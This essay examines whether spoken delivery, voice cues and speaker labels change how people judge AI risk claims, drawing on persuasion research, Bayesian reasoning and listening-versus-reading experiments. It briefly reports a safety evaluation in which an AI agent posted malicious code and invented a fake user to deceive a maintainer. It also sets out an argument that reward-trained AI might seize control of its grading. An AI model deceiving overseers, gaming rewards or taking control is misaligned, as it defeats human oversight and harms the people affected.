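# Does hearing an argument in a persuasive voice change how people weigh AI risk claims?

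## The question and how it can be tested

An AI risk claim is a statement that artificial intelligence may cause serious harm. Some concern harms that already occur, such as fraud and biased decisions, and others concern events as extreme as human extinction. Many people now hear these claims in lectures, podcasts, videos and text that software reads aloud. How the words are spoken may also affect what a listener comes to believe.

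### A lecture and its transcript

In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, three public lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) includes a longer extract. Christiano used "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and control events on Earth as humans do today, and nobody who wanted to stop them could. He found "high" hard to pin down, but put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

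People in the theatre heard those sentences at a certain speed and loudness, with pauses and stresses, from a man they could see. A plain transcript leaves all of this out, and sometimes meaning is lost as a result. In *Transcript*, gustaf (2026) wrote out a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, two researchers who disagree about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky proposed that they show the size of each disagreement by the height of a hand, and his explanation of the scale makes no sense on paper without the bracketed notes of where his hand was. He also announced that they would settle all their open disagreements within the hour, and without the note "[laughter]" a reader could think he was serious.

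Readers can stop, go back over a step and skip what they know. Listeners in a hall cannot, though a recording gives them some of that control. The AI Safety Foundation's *Watch live* (2026), the page for the Toronto livestream, told viewers they could pause and rewind.

Wells, a journalist who had been reading about the risks of AI before the lectures, wrote that the speakers "made it feel more real and urgent". The speakers' voices could explain this, but so could other differences between the lectures and the reading. Wells described the earlier reading as distracted and paid closer attention to the lectures, which also had new details, eminent speakers and a sense of occasion.

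### Medium, voice and source

When someone hears an argument, the medium, voice cues and source cues usually come together. The medium is how the words are delivered, whether by text, audio, video or live speech. Voice cues, which researchers call paralinguistic cues, are the features of speech other than the words, such as pitch, loudness, speed, pauses and intonation. Source cues are information about who is speaking, such as a name, a credential or a label reading "AI-generated".

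Source cues varied a good deal even for Christiano alone. The organiser's programme, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (AI Safety Foundation, 2026), bills the host, Geoffrey Hinton, as a Nobel laureate and Christiano as the founder of the Alignment Research Center. Field captions Christiano's remarks "formerly of OpenAI". Two headlines give his current position instead, BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), although Christiano had stressed in the interview behind Constantin's article that he spoke as a private citizen. All these descriptions are accurate, but a reader who sees "formerly of OpenAI" may picture a critic who left, while one who sees "board member" may picture an insider with access to the company's information.

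Such labels can also be informative. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and be made safe, so an alarmed statement from him is more surprising than the same statement from a lifelong pessimist. Goldberg (2026) quotes the computer scientist Roger Grosse, who thinks Hinton's assessments are more credible because of his long record of work linking AI to human cognition. How much a listener should rely on such cues is a question for theories of persuasion and evidence.

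To isolate the effect of the medium, an experimenter can have one group read an argument and another hear it in the same words. *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) provides a talk in both forms and links to an earlier essay on which the talk draws. Comparing the video with the transcript would come close to a test of medium, whereas comparing it with the essay would also introduce differences in wording. Every recording is in a particular voice, so the experiment always compares text with that voice rather than with audio in general. Using several speakers reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

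To isolate voice cues, an experimenter plays listeners two recordings of the same words, for example one delivered flatly and one with confidence. Ideally the same person makes both, because a second speaker may sound older or have a different accent, and listeners would then be responding partly to who they think is talking. Software-generated speech makes this control easier, since an experimenter can change the pitch or speed of a recording and leave everything else alone.

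A single recording is enough to test whether a source cue changes belief. Half the listeners learn that the speaker sits on OpenAI's board, and the other half learn either that he used to work there or nothing about him. Both groups hear the same recording, so a difference in belief must come from what they learned about the speaker.

### Belief and discernment

If a confident delivery leaves people more worried about AI than a flat one, the voice may have helped them follow a good argument more closely, or it may have made them readier to accept anything the speaker said. An experiment needs a weak argument as well as a strong one to tell these apart.

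Field reports a case that could serve as the strong argument. Christiano described a safety evaluation in which an AI agent posted malicious code to complete a task, then created a fake second user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. A weak argument for the same conclusion might be only that many films have shown machines taking over. The experimenter records both arguments in both voices, assigns each listener one of the four recordings, and asks them to rate the likelihood of an AI takeover from 0 to 100. The average answers below are invented.

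| | Flat voice | Confident voice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong argument | 30 | 34 |
| Weak argument | 24 | 32 |

The confident voice raises average belief across the two arguments from 27 to 33, mostly by raising belief after the weak argument. It therefore lowers discernment, which is how much more a person is moved by strong arguments than by weak ones. With the flat voice, belief is 6 points higher after the strong argument than after the weak one, but with the confident voice the gap is only 2 points.

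The same average rise in belief could also support the opposite conclusion. If the confident voice had produced answers of 40 for the strong argument and 26 for the weak one, the average would again be 33, but the gap would have widened to 14 points. Researchers who tested only the strong argument would see belief rise in both cases, so they could not tell whether the voice helped listeners think or made them credulous. The design also requires researchers to decide in advance which argument is strong, and that decision is open to dispute for AI risk because experts disagree about the arguments themselves.

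### Measuring a change of mind

Listeners in the imaginary experiment give a probability, which suits a study of belief updating, a change in how probable a person thinks a claim is after receiving new information. Words such as "high risk" leave listeners to supply their own number, and Christiano's numbers depend on the period and the conditions. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview held a week after the first lecture and published as video, audio and transcript, he put the danger over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and higher if developers press ahead without precautions. A rating question therefore has to specify the event, the time limit and any assumption about what developers do.

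Averages of probabilities also need some care, because equal changes in percentage points can be very different changes in odds. A nine-point move from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by eleven, from 1 to 99 up to 1 to 9, while a nine-point move from 50% to 59% raises them by less than half.

Many persuasion studies instead use an attitude scale, on which people rate how far they agree with or favour something, often from 1 to 7. Attitudes and probability estimates can change separately, so a study that finds a shift in one has not shown a shift in the other. As Constantin reports, Christiano also argued that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. A listener might support that pause and keep the same estimate of takeover risk, or accept the 10% and still reject the pause.

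Whatever the question, the groups have to be comparable before they hear anything. Comparing the Toronto audience with people who read about the lectures at home would be unfair, because the audience chose to get tickets and may have been more worried to begin with. If researchers randomly assign people to recordings, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce.

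The simplest randomized design measures opinion once, after the recording. A before-and-after design also measures it beforehand, so the analysis can account for each person's starting opinion. Researchers long worried that asking beforehand would distort the result, since people might stick to their first answer to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six studies and found that they tended to give the same results, but that measuring opinion repeatedly gave more precise estimates.

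A much larger test partly contradicts them. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six political experiments on 13,163 American adults and randomly assigned each person to a design. Repeated measurement shrank the effects by about 20% on average, but it also cut the standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, by about half. On balance, Jordan and colleagues still recommend it. The shrinkage was concentrated among people who correctly perceived whether their answer had changed. That fits the old worry that people try to keep their answers consistent, though Jordan and colleagues treat this evidence as only suggestive. Someone who has just typed "5%" for the risk of an AI takeover may well remember the number ten minutes later.

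A within-subject design goes further and gives every person both versions. Each listener then serves as their own comparison, but the version they hear first can affect their response to the second. This carryover is an obvious problem for arguments, because nobody can hear the same argument for the first time twice. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out what it does to the result. Half the participants receive the versions in one order and half in the other, and the analyst averages the two comparisons. If τ is the true average effect, and δ is the difference in average carryover between the two orders, the averaged estimate is

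τ + δ/2.

Carryover does not bias the result if it is equal in both orders. But suppose a confident voice adds 4 points, and hearing it first also raises the later answer to the flat voice by 2 points, while hearing the flat voice first has no effect on the later answer. People who hear the confident version first then show a difference of only 2 points, the rest show 4, and the study's average is 3. Researchers often run a statistical test for carryover and go ahead if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test is weak and that relying on it generally makes researchers more confident than the data justify. The first round remains a valid randomized experiment whatever happens in the second.

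### How many people an experiment needs

One study may use a scale from 0 to 100 and another a scale from 1 to 7. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average answers by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. The result is the standardized effect, written *d*. If answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a voice that raises the average by 2.5 points has an effect of 0.1.

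Small effects need large samples. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, proposed a rule for these settings that is simple enough to memorise:

people per group ≈ 16/*d*².

*Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives the derivation. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. A result passes the 5% threshold if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen four times in five, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total. Setting the true effect, *d*, equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives 15.7/*d*², which Lehr rounds to 16/*d*².

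An effect of 0.2 therefore requires 400 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, so an effect of 0.1 requires 1,600 and an effect of 0.05 requires 6,400. By the same rule, the smallest effect that a study can reliably detect is 4/√*n*, which is 0.4 with 100 people per group. A study of that size rules out very little if it finds no difference between two voices. Any difference it does find is likely to be overestimated, since only an exaggerated result could have passed the threshold.

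Measuring people's views both before and after the argument reduces the number of participants needed. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues that gave each person only one version, asking beforehand shrank effects by about 21% and standard errors by roughly 40%. At those rates, the study would need around 900 people per group instead of 1,600.

Detecting a change in discernment takes more people than detecting a change in belief. Discernment involves four averages, each with its own random error, so by the same reasoning each of the four groups needs about 32/*d*² people, where *d* is now the change in the gap between strong and weak arguments. With a standard deviation of 25, detecting the 6-point rise in belief in the invented table would take about 560 people in total, while detecting the 4-point fall in discernment would take about 5,000. A typical persuasion experiment can therefore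 provide some evidence about whether a voice changes people's beliefs, but almost none about whether it makes them worse at judging arguments.

No known experiment has randomly assigned people to hear an AI risk argument in different voices, so any answer has to rely on related evidence about other topics, kinds of message and speakers.

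## Why a voice might change a judgment, and when it should

In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of why people sometimes judge a message by its arguments and sometimes by the person delivering it. Elaboration is how carefully someone thinks about a message's content, and it takes both motivation and ability. People are more motivated to think when a subject affects their own lives, and less able to when they are distracted or don't know the vocabulary. Strong arguments persuade people who think carefully, while weak ones tend to put them off. People who think little rely on simpler signs, such as how likeable or confident a speaker seems, though most listening falls somewhere between these two extremes.

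*Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* (Guyer, Briñol and colleagues, 2021) applies the model to voices that sound confident. Listeners tend to hear confidence in loud, fast, low-pitched speech and in sentences that fall in pitch at the end. Such a voice can affect attitudes in five ways, depending largely on how hard the listener is thinking.

### Five effects of a confident voice

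Suppose someone is cooking while listening to a podcast in which Christiano argues that AI takeover is a serious risk. They catch little of the argument, but he sounds sure of himself, so they assume he is probably right. They are using his voice as a shortcut, and a bad argument would have persuaded them nearly as well. The shortcut depends on what the listener takes the voice to mean. Guyer and colleagues point out that a low pitch doesn't suggest confidence if the listener thinks the speaker has a cold.

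When a listener hasn't decided whether a podcast deserves attention, the speaker's voice can change how much they think about the arguments. If a confident speaker seems worth listening to, the listener follows more closely and is more likely to notice both the merits of a strong argument and the flaws in a weak one. But the listener may also take the confidence as a sign that they needn't check, or the speech may be too fast to follow. Strong arguments then lose some of their advantage over weak ones. In experiments, falling intonation widened the gap between strong and weak arguments, while very fast speech narrowed it.

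Even a careful listener can form a biased view, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. In Christiano's story, an AI agent posted malicious code and invented a second user. That could be an early sign of dangerous scheming, or it could be a program making mistakes on a badly designed task. A confident voice may push the listener towards the more alarming reading. Such a listener has thought about the evidence and can give reasons for their view, but the voice influenced which reasons came to mind.

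Sometimes the voice is a relevant reason to believe a claim. Guyer and colleagues give the example of an advertisement for a course in public speaking. A confident speaker is some evidence that the course works, but would be no evidence for a photography course. The speaker's voice is also no evidence for most AI risk claims. An exception is the claim that synthetic voices can now fool people on the phone, since a lifelike synthetic recording of that claim helps to prove it.

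Finally, a confident voice can make listeners trust their own thoughts more, mainly when they notice the confidence after having those thoughts. This strengthens objections as well as agreement. A sceptic who has read Christiano's argument, thought of objections and then heard him deliver it confidently could end up surer of those objections.

A confident voice can backfire if it leads listeners to relax and miss the strength of a good argument, or to pay closer attention and notice the flaws in a weak one. Listeners who suspect that a voice is swaying them may also try to correct for it. If they overcorrect, a hesitant speaker becomes more persuasive than a confident one.

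### Can the model be refuted?

The elaboration likelihood model is hard to prove wrong because it allows a confident voice to help, hurt or do nothing. Simply Psychology's reference article *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists this flexibility among the main criticisms of the theory. If the voice helped, a researcher can conclude that listeners used it as a shortcut, and if it hurt, that it discouraged them from thinking about a strong argument.

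The model is easier to test when researchers control how much people think and record their thoughts as well as their final attitudes. It predicts that a confident voice will change distracted listeners' attitudes without changing what they think about the arguments, and will change attentive listeners' attitudes by making their thoughts more favourable. Guyer and colleagues report finding this pattern in experiments on pitch; the opposite pattern would count against the model. The model is much less informative about listeners in between, because it doesn't predict whether a confident voice will make them think more or less.

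Another prediction is that attitudes formed through careful thought last longer and better resist counterarguments. According to Guyer and colleagues, nobody had yet tested this by comparing confident and unconfident speakers. The prediction matters for AI risk because a change of mind is much less important if it fades by the next morning or does not survive the next sceptical article.

The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe raised a different problem, the meaning of "strong". Petty and Cacioppo called an argument strong if people who were told to think about it had mostly favourable thoughts. O'Keefe objected that this makes it true by definition that strong arguments are more persuasive among careful thinkers. If an experiment failed to show the effect, researchers could always conclude that their arguments hadn't been strong.

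*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) gives a partial answer to whether more persuasive arguments are also better ones. Two judges assessed 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments for a compulsory final exam for university students, nine strong and nine weak. They used a separate list of critical questions, such as whether a reported improvement could have another explanation. About 90% of their answers about the strong arguments were favourable, compared with 71% for the weak ones, while 3% counted against the strong arguments and 25% against the weak. These arguments, at least, differed in quality as well as in persuasiveness.

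Even so, people may respond to a different part of argument quality than researchers suppose. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, distinguished how likely an argument makes an outcome seem from how desirable the outcome is. Their participants saw the strong and weak exam arguments as differing only in desirability. One strong argument, for example, was that the exam would lead to higher starting salaries, while a weak one was that it would make students more anxious. An experimenter who copied this approach for AI risk might compare an argument about extinction with one about a minor nuisance, and would learn more about what people fear than about how well they judge evidence. Both arguments need to concern the same outcome and differ in how well they support it.

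Simply Psychology reports that Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's central prediction that argument quality matters more when people think more. This is good evidence that careful thinking changes how people respond to arguments, but it doesn't show which effect a particular voice will have.

### Rules of thumb and feelings

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction between relying on rules of thumb, such as "experts are usually right", and examining the content of a message, but it puts more emphasis on people doing both at once. People think until they feel sure enough for their purposes, and a confident voice may make them feel sure sooner. If they keep thinking, the content can outweigh the rule of thumb, or the rule can influence how they interpret ambiguous content.

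The affect heuristic, as Paul Slovic and other psychologists call it, is judging how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels. It gives feelings a larger role than either model does. Someone who dislikes a technology tends to think it both dangerous and useless, although many dangerous technologies are useful. A grave voice could therefore make AI seem riskier, and perhaps less beneficial, without adding any information. A warm, assured voice might make the danger feel remote, even while the speaker insists that it is real. If listeners instead used confidence as a simple shortcut, they would accept whatever the confident speaker claimed.

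### What a confident voice is worth as evidence

A listener can be right to let a speaker's voice change her judgment. Suppose she thinks an AI risk claim has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. She already knows that the speaker believes it, and the only new information is that he sounds confident. If speakers sound confident about such claims 60% of the time when they are right and 30% of the time when they are wrong, his confident tone is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This is a likelihood ratio of 2. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by this ratio, which gives odds of 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18%.

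The same numbers imply that she should lower her estimate if he sounds hesitant. Speakers who are right sound hesitant 40% of the time and speakers who are wrong 70% of the time, so the ratio is about 0.57 and her estimate should fall to 6%. If she lets confident voices raise her estimate but ignores hesitant ones, she will become more and more worried without good reason.

Nobody knows how much more often speakers sound confident about AI risk when they are right than when they are wrong, and the ratio surely varies between speakers. Confidence is most informative when a speaker shows it only on subjects they understand. If media training makes speakers sound confident 90% of the time when they are right and 85% when they are wrong, the ratio is only 1.06, and a confident delivery should raise a listener's probability that a claim is true from 10% to about 10.5%.

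With a synthetic voice, the confidence may be a software setting. If a publisher uses the "confident" voice for every text, true and false texts get the same delivery. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the listener should stay at 10%. The setting would carry information only if the publisher's choice depended on whether the text was true, for example if they used the confident voice only for claims they had checked.

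Now suppose the publisher releases the text in ten synthetic voices, and the listener hears all ten. If she treats each voice as an independent witness with a likelihood ratio of 2, she doubles her odds ten times, to 1,024 to 9. She becomes about 99% sure of the claim, even though she has heard only one text and no new evidence.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives a general proof that such repetition adds nothing. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for the fact that each of two speakers endorses it. The likelihood ratio for both endorsements together is

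P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H).

The first fraction measures how strongly the first speaker's endorsement alone supports the claim. If the second speaker repeats whatever the first one says, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so the fraction equals 1 and the second endorsement adds no evidence. The same is true if the second speaker repeats only 80% or 40% of the first speaker's opinions, provided the rate is the same for true and false claims.

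A human narrator's agreement to record a text might be evidence that the text is true. Suppose she turns down work she finds implausible, so she agrees to record 90% of true texts but only 60% of false ones. Her agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the author's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2, the two together raise the odds that the text is true from 1:9 to 3:9, or from 10% to 25%.

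Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, discusses a similar objection by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. A student who copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam adds some evidence if he first checked the answer, or at least had reason to think the classmate was good at logic. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, goes further and rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule, arguing that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. But ordinary narration software reads true and false texts alike, so these objections don't make ten recordings stronger evidence than one.

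Barnett's own test is whether a listener could have predicted the additional opinion from those she already knew. If she could have done so with certainty, it adds nothing. In his example, millions of people tell a chicken's sex by its strut, and one woman tells it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. When the millions call a chicken male and the woman calls it female, Barnett thinks an onlooker should consider the two equally likely. By the same reasoning, a thousand researchers who worry about AI, or dismiss the worry, because of one shared argument provide much less evidence than a thousand who reached the same view separately.

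### Argument and authority

A confident voice is evidence, when it is evidence at all, because it may show that the speaker knows something. The speaker may also explain the argument, though, and the listener then has to decide how far to rely on it. Here is a technical argument for AI risk in four steps:

1. Developers train AI systems by rewarding answers that score well with human or automated graders.
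2. Graders make mistakes, so some answers score well without being what the developers wanted.
3. With enough training, a capable system will come to aim at high scores rather than at what the developers wanted.
4. Such a system could score higher if it controlled the grading, so it would try to take control from people.

Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that someone who fully understands an argument has little left to learn from the credentials of the person making it. He reasons that true claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and that experts come to believe these claims because they have seen the arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that a good argument exists, and a listener who has examined the argument no longer needs the sign.

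He illustrates this with a garden sprinkler. The pavement is slippery 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on, and the sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night. If all you know is that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. In the same way,

P(truth | argument, expert's belief) = P(truth | argument).

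A speaker's voice is evidence of what the speaker believes, which is in turn evidence of what is true. If understanding the argument means that the speaker's belief adds no further evidence, then a confident delivery adds none either. Someone who completely understood the four steps should therefore give the same probability after a flat recording as after a confident one.

Yudkowsky allows for exceptions. A listener who can't follow the technical details hears only "impressive noises". Experts are also more likely to know about counterevidence that an argument omits, and judging a single step may take intuitions that develop over decades. Step 3, for example, sounds plausible, but whether training produces systems that aim at scores depends on how neural networks learn, and an expert may know of experiments that point either way.

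Missing counterarguments have already been a problem in the AI risk debate. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the claim that AI would make a "fast take-off", advancing from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. The post argues that being very confident of this in the early or mid-2000s would have been unreasonable, because supporters had not addressed many possible objections. Other writers later published arguments for a slower take-off, and a number of people became more sympathetic to that view. Someone who understood every step of the original case in 2005 would still have lacked those arguments.

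Goldman is more doubtful that laypeople can judge such arguments. He calls a statement esoteric if only experts can know whether it is true, and exoteric if other people can find out. Step 1 of the AI argument is exoteric, since developers publish descriptions of their training methods, and step 2 needs only a few clear examples. Step 3 is esoteric, and step 4 depends both on step 3 and on a disputed inference about what a system with that aim would do. A layperson may understand every sentence and still be unable to tell whether the conclusion follows. When two experts disagree about step 3, hearing both arguments may not help a layperson much.

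Goldman nevertheless thinks that a layperson can find evidence about which expert to trust. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows more, even if the listener can't check the answers. Speed and fluency are much weaker signs, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have both without knowing more. Goldman also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it. So a listener should judge Christiano by how many objections he answers and largely ignore how smoothly he answers them.

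Agreement among other experts can help a layperson decide whom to trust, if those experts are at least partly independent. Credentials can also help, because they show that established experts approved of someone's training. A layperson can also look for biases. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In AI, somebody who works for a developer may gain by playing down the danger, and somebody who runs a safety organisation may raise more money by stressing it.

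The best evidence that an expert deserves trust may be a track record. Today only an expert can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone in the city can look up and check. After several such successes, a layperson has good reason to trust the forecaster. It is much harder to build a track record on predictions of an AI takeover, because by the time anyone could check the prediction, it would be too late to act on it. People can check the same experts' predictions of what AI systems will be able to do in a given year, but someone could be good at those forecasts and bad at judging whether AI will try to take control.

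In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi questions whether expertise deserves this trust. He cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, and that experts share much the same biases. If he is right, a machine learning professor may explain very well how developers train AI systems but estimate the chance of an AI takeover only slightly better than anyone else.

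A layperson who finds the four steps convincing has another reason for caution. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander (2019, first published 2013) describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radical revision of ancient history. The book seemed obviously correct to him, and so did the rebuttals and then the replies to the rebuttals. He went on to sample other unorthodox writers and found them about as convincing as Velikovsky, although their theories contradicted each other. At least some of the arguments had to be wrong, so being convinced was evidently no guide to the truth in this field. He decided to accept the archaeology professors' view and ignore arguments against it, even ones he couldn't answer.

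Alexander's reasoning is Bayesian. If false arguments in a field sound just as convincing to you as true ones, finding one convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and you should keep your previous opinion. A listener who starts at 10% and cannot find a flaw in the argument about AI training may reasonably stay at 10% if she has good reason to think that a clever speaker could have given her a false argument that she couldn't fault either.

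This defence is harder to apply to AI than to ancient history, because Alexander could rely on a consensus among archaeologists, while experts disagree about the risk of an AI takeover. Under his rule the listener stays at 10%, but the rule doesn't establish whether 10% was a sensible place to start. Refusing to change her mind is also right only if true and false arguments are equally convincing. If she would find 95% of true arguments and 80% of false ones convincing, the ratio of the two is 1.19 and her estimate should rise to about 12%.

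Alexander recognises that the policy has a drawback. People who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become cranks or even terrorists, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. A public that dismissed every strange-sounding argument would not be misled by Velikovsky, but it would also ignore an accurate early warning about AI that sounded strange.

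A persuasive voice makes the problem worse if it helps bad arguments more than good ones. Suppose a listener would find 90% of true arguments and 45% of false ones convincing if she read them. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and should raise her probability that an argument is true from 10% to 18%. If a gifted speaker raises those figures to 95% and 85%, she will be convinced more often, but the ratio falls to 1.12 and her probability should rise only to about 11%.

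## Experiments comparing hearing, reading and watching

Researchers have compared the effects of reading, hearing and watching the same words, using product descriptions, trick questions, political adverts and job applications, but apparently not arguments about AI risk.

### New technologies sound safer than they read

The experiments closest in subject to AI risk are about the risks of new technology. *Language Modality Influences Risk Perception* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, 2023) reports three online experiments with 984 people. In the first, participants learned about the advantages and disadvantages of five technologies, including vaccine strips and a nanoplastic bottle. One group read the descriptions, while the other heard a 22-year-old man read them aloud in a neutral tone. Participants then rated how risky and how beneficial each technology was, from 1 to 9.

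Both the readers and the listeners heard the man speak the general instructions and saw his photograph. This makes it less likely that the listeners rated the technologies differently just because they liked him.

Listeners rated the technologies less risky than readers did (5.21 against 5.57) and more beneficial (7.58 against 7.19). Neither difference was statistically significant alone, but the gap between benefit and risk was significantly wider for listeners. A larger second experiment, which added a female speaker, gave similar results, with risk ratings of 5.48 for listeners and 5.82 for readers.

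The third experiment is the most convincing because the researchers registered its design and analysis in advance and made a prediction that could easily have failed. They predicted that hearing about familiar technologies would make no difference, because people already have settled feelings about them. Each participant therefore judged three new technologies and three familiar ones: genetically modified food, nuclear energy and pesticides.

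| Average rating (1 to 9) | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies: risk | 5.79 | 6.37 |
| New technologies: benefit | 7.07 | 6.67 |
| Familiar technologies: risk | 7.28 | 7.31 |
| Familiar technologies: benefit | 7.35 | 7.37 |

For the new technologies, the standardized difference in perceived risk was about 0.36, compared with about 0.24 in the first experiment and 0.23 in the second. Even the largest of the three experiments had fewer than 200 people in each group and could reliably detect only effects of about 0.29 or more, so the true effect may be closer to the lower figures.

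### Why listeners were less worried

Geipel and colleagues think hearing about a new technology made people feel better about it, and that they then judged its risks by that feeling, as the affect heuristic predicts. In the second and third experiments, the researchers also asked participants how much they liked each technology, how good or bad they found it and how favourable their opinion was. In the third experiment, listeners rated the new technologies 6.42 on an 11-point scale, and readers rated them 6.00. Listeners' and readers' ratings of familiar technologies did not differ significantly.

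A mediation analysis estimates how much of the difference in ratings could have come through feelings. The researchers subtracted each person's benefit rating from their risk rating. Hearing lowered this score by 0.99 points and raised feelings by 0.42 points. Among people who received the descriptions in the same medium, each extra point of good feeling went with a score 1.35 points lower. Multiplying 0.42 by 1.35 gives 0.57, so feelings could account for a little over half of the 0.99 points. In the second experiment, they could account for 0.44 of the 0.54 points.

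The calculation assumes that feelings shaped the risk ratings, but the researchers randomized only the medium, not people's feelings. Someone who has decided that a bottle is safe will probably also say that they like it, and asking how good or bad it is nearly repeats the question about risk. Geipel and colleagues consider the third experiment causal evidence because hearing changed the risk ratings only where it changed feelings, but the same pattern would appear if people judged the risks first and their feelings followed.

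They also considered other explanations. Speech may be easier to take in than text, because rhythm and pauses help show a sentence's structure, and people tend to like what they process easily. In that case listeners should have enjoyed the task more than readers, but they enjoyed it less. Or speech may take more effort, because the words are gone once spoken. An earlier experiment by King and Slovic counts against this, since giving readers of the same descriptions an extra mental task did not affect their feelings about the technologies.

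Inattention is harder to rule out. Listeners felt less involved than readers, and this partly accounted for the difference in their ratings. People process pleasant information more easily than unpleasant information, so a half-attentive listener may take in the benefits and miss some of the risks. But listeners were not consistently worse than readers at recognising which benefits and risks the descriptions had mentioned.

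### Would AI also sound safer?

On a familiarity scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the new technologies 2.24 on average and the familiar ones 3.92. AI in general would probably now score closer to nuclear energy than to vaccine strips, which suggests that hearing about it would make little difference. But a particular risk claim can still be new. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may never have heard of an AI agent inventing a second user to get its code accepted.

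The familiar technologies had also all been through long public controversies, while the new ones were products a person might buy or use. If controversy rather than familiarity removed the effect, AI again looks more like nuclear energy than like a plastic bottle.

A bigger problem is that warnings about AI are often one-sided, whereas Geipel and colleagues gave everyone a balanced description of technologies that people generally liked. They acknowledge that speech may intensify whatever feeling people already have. They suggest testing this with insect-based food, which most people dislike and might seem riskier to listeners than to readers.

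A spoken warning about AI could therefore worry people more or less than a written one. Listeners will worry less if speech makes any new subject feel more pleasant, or if they pay less attention and miss parts of the warning. They will worry more if speech intensifies an existing unease about AI. The speakers in these experiments kept their voices neutral, which few people do when warning about extinction.

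### Trick questions

Listeners may be worse at spotting a bad argument, even if they end up no more or less worried on average. In *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, Geipel and Keysar ran five experiments with 1,243 people, using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In one question, you overtake the person in second place in a race and have to say what place you are in now. The tempting answer is first, but you are second because the leader is still ahead of you.

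In one experiment, people solved 35% of riddles containing a trap after reading them and 25% after hearing them. On questions without a trap, such as what Rudolph's nose did for Santa's sleigh, readers scored 88% and listeners 87%. Geipel and Keysar conclude that listeners understood and remembered the questions but were more likely to go with their first intuition. But the questions without a trap were much easier, so a small loss of memory or attention might not have lowered listeners' scores on them.

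Readers could also reread a riddle before answering. To remove this advantage, Geipel and Keysar had another group read each riddle one phrase at a time, with no way to go back. Listeners solved 37%, the phrase-by-phrase readers 47% and ordinary readers 54%. Rereading therefore explains less than half of the difference between listeners and ordinary readers. Some of the rest may be due to speed, since the phrase-by-phrase readers could linger over a phrase, while listeners had to keep up with the speaker.

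In another experiment, people judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. People tend to accept invalid arguments when they believe the conclusion and reject valid ones when they don't, which is called belief bias. An example of an invalid argument with a believable conclusion is "All living things need water, and roses need water, so roses are living things." The same reasoning would show that cats are dogs, because all dogs need water and so do cats. Every argument in the experiment was either invalid with a believable conclusion or valid with an unbelievable one. Readers judged 60% of them correctly and listeners 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference was only just statistically significant.

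If this result carries over to AI risk, people who hear an argument will judge it more by whether they already believe its conclusion. Listeners who find AI takeover absurd will be more likely to dismiss a good argument for it, and listeners who expect it will be more likely to accept a bad one. These errors could cancel out, so average belief might stay the same even if people became worse at telling good arguments from bad ones.

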